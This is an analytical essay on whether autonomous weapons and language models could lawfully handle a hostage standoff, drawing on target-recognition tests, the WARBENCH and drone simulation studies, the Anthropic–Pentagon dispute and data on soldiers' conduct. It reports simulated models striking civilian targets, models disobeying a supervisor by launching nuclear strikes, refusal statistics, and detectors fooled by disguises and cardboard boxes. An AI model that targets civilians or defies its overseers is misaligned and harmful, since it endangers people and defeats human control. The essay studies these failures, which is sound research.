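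Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests that a robot might identify enemy troops by their weapons, finding every human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That could work on a battlefield that civilians have left. In the house, it would mark the hostage with the rifle as a fighter, along with any hostage who had a captor's gun at his head. Sparrow adds that the robot would also have to find the civilians, and in 2015 he thought it might be many years before robots could tell insurgents from civilians in a city.

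### Recognising surrender

A robot that has correctly identified an enemy soldier must still notice when he drops his weapon, leaves cover and raises his hands, and a single image may not be enough to show this. Because the signals of surrender vary, even between types of unit, Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's power. He also intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that they could not reasonably miss it.

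Surrender is easy to recognize when a fighter stands in the doorway with empty hands raised. A wounded man behind an overturned table who pushes his rifle away across the floor may also be surrendering, but the robot might detect only an arm and a moving gun.

Fighters could also exploit a robot that spares everyone with raised hands. They could raise their hands whenever it approached and start shooting again once it had gone. Sparrow accepts that the robot could detect the trick if they opened fire at once. It would then have to decide whether to believe the same men the next time, when their surrender might be sincere. A robot also probably can't take prisoners. Sparrow thinks a man who has surrendered to one may rightfully rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time if no soldiers are near enough to take custody of him. Sparing him would still be the correct decision, but soldiers would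 have to follow the robot in for the surrender to last.

Sparrow describes three standards for how reliable the robot should be but doesn't choose between them. It could match what soldiers actually achieve, match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check, or come close to never attacking anyone who has surrendered. He argues that people who value the laws of war because they reduce suffering should accept the lowest standard, since a robot that met it would do no more harm than the soldier it replaced. People who think a surrendered man has a right not to be attacked should, in his view, demand at least the middle one.

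The robot could avoid this problem by shooting only at people who are firing at that moment, since they have clearly not surrendered. This would also spare the hostage with the rifle unless his captors made him shoot. Sparrow objects that fighters would stop firing whenever such a robot was near, which they may lawfully do, so it would lose much of its military value. But a pause in the firing would greatly help the soldiers pinned down outside the house, because they could carry their wounded away. The robot would be less useful if the captors were about to kill the hostages, because it could not react until the first shot.

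### Confident mistakes

In 2021, according to Military Times, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target recogniser. The program had worked well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was then right about 25 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data.

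That result is a serious problem for certainty thresholds like the one in Arkin's ethical governor. With the threshold at 0.9, a program like this one could have cleared the robot to fire at targets that were mostly misidentified. The threshold works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the targets scored at 0.9 are identified correctly. A program can be well calibrated on familiar images and badly calibrated on others. Armies often have many images of one kind, such as overhead views, but few of other kinds, and probably very few taken by a robot in the doorway of a room full of hostages.

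US Marines found another weakness in a detector that DARPA was developing. Business Insider recounts the test from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre. Engineers spent six days training the system with a team of Marines. Eight of the Marines then tried to reach the robot, which stood in the middle of a traffic circle, without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* explains that the system came from DARPA's Squad X programme and had learned to recognise people. It missed these Marines because they no longer looked or moved like the people it had learned from.

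The Marines were trying to avoid detection, but a hostage could go undetected by accident while lying under a blanket or curled up behind a sofa. A robot that counts the people in the house before deciding whether to fire the missile could miss the hostages and kill them.

### What has improved

Machines have become much better at recognising objects since those two episodes. Ramirez (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, reports that a model with extra training for the task identified fine details of targets in a public set of military radar images with 98 per cent accuracy. But a person's legal status can change from one minute to the next, unlike the features that distinguish one military vehicle from another.

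High accuracy on a fixed set of images can also fall when the camera is on a moving machine. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) tested a small indoor drone that responds to hand signals only after verifying the user's face. With the same threshold, the face check wrongly rejected the authorised user 23 times as often on the drone's video as on the offline images, because compression, motion blur and lighting degraded the picture. That figure comes from one cheap drone and wouldn't carry over exactly to a military robot. But if a robot misjudged 1 hostage in 100 on test photographs and its error rate rose by a similar factor, it would misjudge nearly 1 in 4 inside the house.

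General-purpose models can now sort some targets from bystanders with no special training. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulated four drones defending an area against four intruders, with language models choosing each drone's task. The simulation also included a bird and two civilian drones, and the models were given a picture of every object. A defender that collided with a bird or civilian drone was lost. Over five runs in each of two roles, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol lost no defenders this way. Each team using a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost three to five of its twenty defenders this way. When GPT-6.1 Sol commanded the whole team, it sent a defender after a bird or civilian drone in only 2 of the 361 decision rounds in which it saw one.

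Ullah and colleagues then replaced the intruders' pictures with photographs of real drones that engineers had built from stuffed birds. The disguise was poor, with mechanical parts visible, two of the four drones in somebody's hand and one on an office desk. Yet GPT-6.1 Sol ignored intruders in 59 per cent of its decisions in one role and 61 per cent in the other, up from 1 and 16 per cent. Adding the sentence "Some red intruders may be disguised as birds" cut those figures to 0 and 25 per cent, but the cheaper model improved much less.

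A stronger model therefore made far fewer mistakes about genuine bystanders, but a crude trick still fooled it unless someone had predicted the trick and warned it. In the house, the likely trick is a captor who drops his rifle and sits down among the hostages. A commander could warn the robot about that too, but the warning might also make it more likely to mistake real hostages for captors. Telling a bird from a drone is also much easier than telling a frightened captive from his guard, and the models worked from clear reference pictures rather than video from a moving camera.

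### Legal judgment when the facts are supplied

Tests that describe a scene in words assess a model's judgment without testing its perception. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these tests, *WARBENCH*, on nine language models in January and February 2026. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries and places. About a fifth of the scenarios are urban, and the set includes dilemmas such as human shields and military positions beside protected buildings. The model plays a commander and writes a plan.

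Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists. Three language models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then applied the checklists to each plan, and their majority vote determined the legal scores. All three were also among the nine models being tested.

The table gives the share of legal constraints that each model mentioned, the share that its plans respected (its compliance score), and the share of scenarios it refused to answer.

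| Model | Mentioned | Complied | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

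The last three are small models that can run on a laptop. The other six run in data centres.

Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations. Attacks on protected sites accounted for 27 per cent, indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19 per cent and forbidden weapons for 11 per cent. The rest were miscellaneous. The best models mostly erred in close cases, for example by misjudging proportionality when several military aims competed. The small models often approved direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them.

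Even a model that scores 92 per cent could break at least one constraint more than 8 per cent of the time, because the score counts each constraint separately. The house involves at least four: distinction, proportionality, precautions and the protection of anyone who surrenders. If a model respected each with a probability of 0.92 and its errors were independent, it would respect all four about 72 per cent of the time.

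Letting models mark their own work is an obvious weakness, so Li and colleagues compared the models they tried as judges with human experts on 27 scenarios. On average, the judges agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time with the checklists and 71.1 per cent without them. Each scenario in a sample of 27 accounts for almost four percentage points, and the judges' error rate is about as large as Claude Opus 4.6's violation rate, so the order of the top few models may mean little. Judging errors of that size could not, however, explain the gap between 92 and 31 per cent.

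Refusing more often was not associated with better legal judgment. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and it complied with the law less often when it did answer. The three commercial models refused the scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, which were just as violent. A robot whose software refused in this way would hold fire in the basic hostage case, perhaps rightly, but it would also do nothing if the captors were killing the hostages.

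*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that measured only refusals. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests to break the laws of war, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians, and most of the models refused over 90 per cent. This is good evidence that the models recognise an openly criminal order. But an order such as "Eliminate the hostiles in the building" can be lawful, and the danger then lies in how the machine carries it out.

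### Noticing a rule and obeying it

In WARBENCH, the models that mentioned more of the constraints also obeyed more of them. Li and colleagues infer that most violations happen because a model fails to recognize that a rule applies, rather than because it recognizes the rule and breaks it. A correlation across nine models is fairly weak support, since larger models tend to do better at most tasks. Better evidence comes from running the same model with and without its reasoning mode, in which it works through the problem before answering. In the five models that had such a mode, compliance was 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points higher with reasoning on, while the military quality of their plans barely changed. The reasoning often included a check that the target was not a protected site.

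Li and colleagues suggest that a simple instruction to list three legal constraints before recommending anything could bring the same benefit. That seems plausible, but the gain they measured came from the models' built-in reasoning modes.

A model can also state a constraint and still produce a plan that breaks it. In one scenario, rebels hold a six-storey building that overlooks the government's supply road. A maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people stands behind the building, across a shared courtyard. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan barred tanks from shelling the building because the rubble would fall on the hospital. But it also ordered snipers to shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles, which Li and colleagues place in the same courtyard. The plan apparently didn't account for what the explosions would do to the hospital.

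In another experiment, the models chose their targets from a list, so they were very unlikely to mistake what they were attacking. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three language models play out an international air crisis. In each run, six copies of one model governed six invented countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each copy wrote out its private reasoning and chose three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions stopped short of a strike, such as diplomacy and cyber operations. The other half were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran each model 30 times and counted the strikes on civilian targets.

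| Model | Civilian-target strikes per run (95% confidence interval) | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | about two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | about one-third |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | about one-sixth |

The intervals are wide, and the only statistically supported difference in the number of strikes is between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 both did better than LLaMA-3.1 on whether a run contained any such strike, but the data do not show which of those two did better.

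Six countries choosing three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices in a run, so even LLaMA-3.1 picked a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The strikes came in clusters. Gemini-2.5's average works out to 27 strikes, all in five of its 30 runs, so both it and LLaMA-3.1 made about five strikes in each run that had any. The models seem to have differed mainly in how often a run included an attack on civilians, and much less in how many attacks followed the first. One possible reason is that the countries retaliated against each other.

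The models also showed less restraint over time. Drinkall gave each type of dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These numbers are useful only for comparison, since they ignore factors such as warnings and the time of day. The increase is still a reason to test a robot over a long siege as well as in a single decision, because it might become less careful as the siege goes on.

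Drinkall acknowledges that offering a menu in which half the options are strikes may encourage violence. The study also had no human group to compare the models with, and its three models are now old. But every agent wrote out its reasoning before acting, and this didn't prevent the attacks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from 2025 simulations of crises involving twelve models. Stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices, and some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. The gains in WARBENCH are compatible with these findings if reasoning mainly prevents oversights, because a model that has decided a missile strike is worth the hostages' deaths could use the same reasoning to justify it.

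### When reports are missing or disagree

The scenarios in WARBENCH normally give the model a full and accurate account. To imitate the confusion of war, Li and colleagues reran the tests with some of the sentences deleted. They scored these runs on decision quality, which covers the choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of one's own troops. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 with the full account, 0.74 with 40 per cent of the sentences missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Its score was 0.48 when they instead replaced 40 per cent of the information with conflicting reports.

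The decision quality score does not measure whether a plan spares civilians, so these figures don't show that the plans became less lawful. The way the plans failed is more worrying. When large parts of the information were missing, the models did not reliably become cautious or request more. When details about nearby civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, the models often compared only the troop numbers. When reports contradicted each other, the models tended to pick one and ignore the other.

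In the house, one sensor might report five people and another nine. The correct response is to look again, wait or call the commander. A model that accepts the report of five fighters will weigh its options without counting the hostages.

### A model small enough for the robot

The models that scored best in these tests run in data centres, so a robot can use them only while its radio link works. If an enemy jams the link, the robot also loses contact with its human commander and would have to decide alone, using whatever model it carries.

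Memory is the first constraint on which models can run on battlefield hardware. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, which need about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. The laptop that Li and colleagues used to represent battlefield hardware has a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes. Llama-3.2-3B, with about 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, needs around 6 gigabytes and fits easily. It respected 31.0 per cent of the legal constraints.

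Smaller or faster hardware may require compression, which stores each of a model's numbers with fewer bits and therefore less precisely. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell to 19.0 per cent at 8 bits and 7.5 per cent at 4 bits. Phi-3 Mini's fell from 35.0 to 12.0 per cent and Qwen3.5-4B's from 38.5 to 14.5. Compliance fell proportionally further than the military quality of the plans, so checking only the quality of a compressed model's plans could miss most of the damage. Some of the drop may be due to incoherence, since these models planned badly even at full precision. Li and colleagues compressed only the small models, and a larger one might be less affected.

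The small models were also slow, taking 27 to 31 seconds per decision at full precision and 17 to 20 when compressed to 4 bits. The compressed models met the researchers' five-second limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios. A fighter can drop his rifle and raise his hands in two seconds, so a robot acting on a 17-second decision could shoot a man who had surrendered while the model was still deciding.

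Designers can avoid some of this delay by dividing the work between a slow model and a fast program. In the drone simulation, the language model chose a task once a second while a conventional controller adjusted the flight ten times a second. In the house, a language model could similarly decide whether the robot enters or waits, while a faster program could stop each shot. But the faster program would have to recognise the surrender, and the language model's legal knowledge would be of little help to it.

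Ullah and colleagues also paused the game while each model answered, so response time did not count against the models. GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 5.7 seconds and the cheaper model 2.0. Speed is a smaller problem for headquarters staff, who have better computers and more time. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, AI tools in a 2025 US Air Force exercise produced ten strike plans in about eight seconds, though not all of them would have worked, while human staff needed 16 minutes to produce three.

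Relying on a distant commander also carries risks. When Ullah and colleagues limited the drones' radio range, only 61 per cent of the orders that would have changed a drone's task arrived. The share of runs in which intruders got past the centrally commanded team rose by 18 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 36 points. A team whose drones bid for tasks among themselves did about as well as before. However, each drone in that team still had uninterrupted access to its language model, which a jammed robot would have only if it carried the model on board.

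Small models are improving, and the best current ones may do considerably better than the three tested in WARBENCH, two of which date from 2024. The comparison still suggests that a data-centre model's score should not be treated as evidence about a robot that cannot connect to the data centre.

### What the scores leave out

The written description in the hospital scenario identifies the building as a hospital and states that dust hides the Red Cross signs on its roof. A robot flying overhead would see a dusty roof, and might never identify the building unless somebody had loaded the hospital's position beforehand. WARBENCH measures what a model does after it has been given this information.

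Errors in perception and judgment add up. If the robot identifies each person with 95 per cent accuracy, it has about a 63 per cent chance of identifying all nine correctly. If its model also complies with the law 92 per cent of the time, the chance of getting both steps right falls to 58 per cent. Neither figure comes from a test in a real building, and some mistakes would be harmless, but a high score on a written test does not show how well the robot would do the whole task.

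A benchmark also needs an agreed right answer, which is easiest to find for rules such as the ban on attacking a hospital. For proportionality, the experts wrote a checklist for comparing the expected advantage with the expected harm, using past cases. Human experts disagree about such comparisons, and disproportionate force was the largest category of violations. Under a checklist written by other lawyers, some of the plans that failed might have passed, and vice versa.

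The military side of the scoring involves similar choices. In the hospital scenario, where some of the rebels are children, DeepSeek-V3.2's plan required snipers to confirm a hostile act before firing and not to shoot anyone merely for carrying a weapon. Li and colleagues list this rule among the plan's failures because the delay would get soldiers killed. They may be right about that battle, but in the house the same rule would save the hostage with the rifle.

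More capable models have come out since February 2026 and would probably score higher. GPT-6.1 Sol's performance with birds and civilian drones suggests that a stronger model can make far fewer mistakes about bystanders, but that test involved no people. WARBENCH would measure how well a new model applies the law to a written account, but not whether a robot running that model could find the four hostages.

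### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has said publicly that its models are not good enough for this work. It signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025. The department later demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

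In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). But he calls the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and writes that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. He says Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and the department had not accepted.

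The statement gives no error rates, so it is only evidence of what Anthropic believes. It deserves some weight because Anthropic knows its models better than outsiders do and risked losing business by making it. It is also consistent with WARBENCH, in which Anthropic's model ranked first but still broke about one legal constraint in twelve.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, responded that it had no wish to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The department did not respond by claiming that the models were reliable. The dispute was largely about who sets the limits. Emil Michael, a senior official in the department, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the US military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario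 Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reports that an official told Axios that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all been more willing than Anthropic to work with the Pentagon. Drinkall notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta have removed bans on military use from their policies. Armies have many uses for a model, so a developer willing to sell them one does not necessarily think it could choose targets in a house.

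The department then labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain under two separate legal powers, and Anthropic challenged both designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August 2026. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to treat its continued reliance on Claude as a security risk. The ruling concerns the department's powers and neither supports nor weakens Amodei's claim about reliability.

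## How well soldiers and commanders decide in the same situations

A robot that broke one legal constraint in twelve could still do less harm than the soldiers it replaced if those soldiers broke more. Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He doesn't expect robots to behave perfectly in battle, but he is convinced that "they can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing".

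### Why a robot might do better

Arkin's main reason is that a robot doesn't have to survive. A soldier who waits to see whether an armed man is about to fire may die waiting, so he has a strong motive to shoot first. A commander can sacrifice a robot, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain.

A robot also feels no fear, anger or frustration. Arkin expects it to eventually have better sensors, including through-wall radar, and to combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. It might deter crimes by recording what the soldiers beside it do.

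He also expects robots to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. This reason looks weaker now that language models have made much the same mistake. When Li and colleagues gave language models contradictory reports, the models tended to pick one and ignore the other.

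Arkin borrows a list of reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, profit and the wish to dominate, and calls such thinking alien to artificial intelligence. He seems right about revenge. But the list also includes killing civilians because it helps to win the war, which a machine would do if it measured success only by the number of fighters killed. It also includes killing them reluctantly, through error or as collateral damage, and a machine that mistook a hostage for a captor would make such an error.

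Some of his evidence even favours human soldiers. He cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15 per cent of the American infantrymen interviewed after Second World War engagements had fired at the enemy. Historians have since doubted Marshall's figures, but if the figures are roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill. That reluctance probably protects some civilians as well as enemies, and a robot would have it only if someone built it in.

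### What American troops said in 2006

Much of Arkin's case against soldiers relies on a survey of US troops in Iraq, published in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines answered it between 28 August and 3 October 2006. The survey was the fourth of its kind during the war and the first to ask about ethics.

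Human Rights First listed the shares who agreed with several statements:

| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it will save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to gather information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |

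In the survey reported in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), 37 per cent of soldiers said they had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces, 13 per cent said they had damaged property unnecessarily, and 6 per cent said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily. Eleven per cent said that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to get the job done. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels, which fits Arkin's view that emotion causes much of the harm.

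None of these questions was about whether anyone had wrongly killed a civilian. The closest was whether the respondent would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, and the published figures for that question conflict. Arkin reports that 45 per cent of soldiers did not agree that they would, while Warner and colleagues report that only 44 per cent would.

Callous attitudes are a warning sign, but they do not show how many people soldiers killed. Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, said the troops were not acting on the thoughts about torture they had reported. The survey could not confirm that. It also could not show how often soldiers shoot the wrong person in good faith, because a soldier who had killed a hostage by honest mistake could truthfully have denied every kind of misconduct on the list.

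Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war in combat, even after training. Warner and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. In the winter of 2007–08, officers in one brigade in Iraq led their troops in discussions of clips from war films such as *Platoon*, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers from the brigade before the training and 421 about three months after it. Reports of needless damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and the training had also taught soldiers which answers their commanders wanted. Still, if only half the improvement was real, it was large for such a short training.

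Orders can also lower the standard for protecting civilians. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) reports that the Israeli military loosened its targeting rules immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, letting mid-level commanders order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Whether a robot decides better than a human soldier therefore depends partly on the rules the army sets for its soldiers.

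### Mistakes and crimes

Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US government, has spent years studying the military's records of civilian casualties. By his account, roughly half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan happened because troops or aircrew mistook civilians for the enemy. In much of the rest, they attacked a real target without realising that civilians were there, and rage and cruelty played little part in either kind of case.

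If misidentification causes half of all incidents and better recognition software prevents half of those, incidents fall by a quarter, provided that the software adds no new mistakes. Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski propose tools of this kind in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), such as software that warns of civilians who have wandered into the target area or recognises the symbols that mark a hospital. A person can still make the decision when using any of these tools. Lewis also argues in *Redefining Human Control* (2018) that people can protect civilians throughout the planning of an attack, and that having a person fire the weapon is a poor safeguard by itself.

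The records cover only incidents that the military knew about and acknowledged. They do not count occasions when troops correctly held fire, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate per decision.

Lewis's work also complicates Arkin's point about survival. The Guardian reported in 2013 that his classified study, covering a year from mid-2010, had found drone strikes in Afghanistan about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. Drone crews sit thousands of miles from the target and have nothing to fear from it. The two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions, and their crews had different training, so the figure doesn't show that distance made people careless, but it does suggest that safety alone didn't make them accurate.

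### The men doing push-ups

*How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* (Anderson, 2010) describes a drone crew that came within minutes of a serious mistake in August 2007. A pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada was flying an armed Reaper over eastern Afghanistan when he saw four men on a hilltop. It was two in the morning there, an American raiding party was due to pass within hours, and nobody had reported friendly troops on the hill. The crew agreed that the men were insurgents. Their commander, Colonel David Sullivan, ordered the ten-minute countdown to a missile launch.

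Then he noticed that two of the men were doing sit-ups and push-ups. He had watched small Taliban units for years and had never known them to exercise. Commanders on the ground checked with their units once more, and Sullivan saw one of the figures pick up a phone. He stopped the strike on the four men, who were American soldiers.

People often cite this story in favour of human judgment, and Sullivan himself asked how anyone would write software for that kind of instinct. A program might well have labelled the movement "exercise" and treated it as unimportant, since the clue mattered only to someone who knew how the Taliban behaved. But the humans had already got the answer wrong. A doubt, ten minutes to act on it, and someone to call saved the soldiers. A robot could have all three if its designers made it refer anything unusual to a person, although it would probably refer many harmless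 things too.

The case involved friendly troops rather than civilians, and people retold it because it ended well. Nobody knows how many other crews noticed something equally odd and fired anyway.

### Three hostages with a white cloth

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, killed three Israeli hostages: Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz. The Israeli military published its inquiry two weeks later.

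Soldiers had already missed several chances to find the men. On 10 December, troops heard cries for help in Hebrew from a building and suspected a trick to lure them inside. On 14 December, a drone filmed signs on a nearby building that read "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages", and the military again suspected a trap. The next day the three came out shirtless, one of them carrying a stick with a white cloth tied to it. A soldier judged them a threat and opened fire. Two died at once. The third fled, wounded, into a building and called out in Hebrew, and the battalion commander ordered his men to stop shooting. When the hostage came out again, two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead.

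The inquiry concluded that the army had failed to rescue the hostages and that the deaths were preventable. It found no malice and said the soldiers had done what they believed was right at that moment. The military had acknowledged from the start that the shooting broke its rules of engagement.

This is probably the best real example in support of Arkin's argument. The soldiers did not need to recognise the men as hostages, because unarmed men under a white flag would have had a strong claim to protection as surrendering fighters. A robot could have waited because it had no life to risk, and it is quite feasible to build software that recognises bare hands and a white cloth in daylight. An order to cease fire would also have reached every robot on a working radio link, despite the noise of the tank.

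The suspicion of a trap is harder to remove. The soldiers had heard that Hamas used Hebrew voices as bait, and a commander who believed this could give a robot the same warning. The robot might then discount the white cloth as the soldiers did. Passing on the drone's pictures of the signs, and saying that the signs might be genuine, might have helped more than any improvement in the soldiers' aim or reactions.

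### The house in Be'eri

On 7 October 2023, about 40 Hamas gunmen held some fifteen hostages in and around a house in Be'eri, a kibbutz near Gaza. This is the closest real event to the hostage case, and it included almost all of that case's variants at once. One gunman surrendered and brought out a hostage, Yasmin Porat, who told the Israeli forces about the people still inside. The forces surrounded the house, tried to negotiate and came under fire for hours.

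Towards evening, Brigadier General Barak Hiram brought up a tank. He later told The New York Times that, after the gunmen fired a rocket-propelled grenade, he ordered the tank commander to break in "even at the cost of civilian casualties". The tank fired, and troops stormed the house. All but two of the hostages died.

The military's inquiry, published in July 2024 after bereaved relatives demanded one, defended the decision. It found that the forces heard shooting inside the house, that the gunmen said they would kill themselves and the hostages, and that the commanders used the tank professionally and after reasonable deliberation. According to the inquiry, tank fire harmed no civilian inside the house, though shrapnel hit two outside. It concluded that the captors probably murdered most of the hostages, and called for further examination of how they died. Hadas Dagan, the other survivor,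 had been lying outside the house beside her husband, who was killed there.

Waiting was no longer safe if the captors had begun to kill the hostages, but more talking might have saved people if the shots meant something else. The decision depended on interpreting the sounds and threats, and better image recognition would have helped very little. The army was also investigating its own conduct, and after nine months it still could not establish for certain how each hostage had died. A researcher who used this case to test robots would have no established correct decision to compare theirs with.

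### The captain and the mother and child

In Gary Solis's example, an American captain trying to save two wounded men fired missiles at a building with a mother and child inside. The captain knew more than the commanders at Be'eri. Zając quotes Solis as saying that there is "no matrix, no order, no formula" for resolving such dilemmas.

Thomas Hurka proposes something like a formula, roughly one enemy civilian killed for each soldier saved, but he calls the comparison imprecise and would not condemn an attack merely because it killed 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers. His rule only just allows the captain's choice if both of the wounded would otherwise have died.

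The captain could not have known that both men would die, and that uncertainty affects what the rule allows. Suppose each had a 60 per cent chance of dying without the strike and a 10 per cent chance after it. The strike would then save one soldier on average (2 × 0.5) and kill two civilians, which is twice as many as Hurka accepts. A machine might estimate those chances better than a man under fire, or at least without wanting a particular answer, but it would be no better placed to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable for each soldier saved.

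Philosophers disagree widely about that rate. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, writing about Israel's military code, put the safety of soldiers first. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer give priority to civilians of every nationality. David Luban holds that soldiers' and civilians' lives have equal value. The captain is easy to defend on Kasher and Yadlin's view and very difficult to defend on Margalit and Walzer's.

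Sending a robot might avoid some of this argument. If a robot could have driven the fighters out or carried the wounded to safety under fire, the captain would have had another feasible option, and the missiles would have been much harder to justify.

### Experts who judge the same attack

Even if philosophers disagree about the captain's case, the people who advise on attacks or order them might still agree in practice. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unreliable Protection* by questioning 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public.

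Everyone read about the same imaginary war, in which one country has invaded another without justification. The defenders have a brief chance to bomb a target beside a crowded neighbourhood, and no less harmful method would work. The target was the enemy's general headquarters in one version and a fairly small air base in another. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could say that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible even with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number of civilian deaths that they had to specify. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

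*Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports the numbers people gave. The range in brackets covers the middle half of the answers.

| Group | Headquarters: median deaths allowed | Air base: median deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
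| US public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

A quarter of the academics would have accepted at most 50 deaths in an attack on the headquarters, and another quarter would have accepted 500 or more. Only 66 academics and 99 officers named a number for that target, so the exact medians are uncertain, but the small sample is unlikely to explain a tenfold spread within the middle half of the academics' answers.

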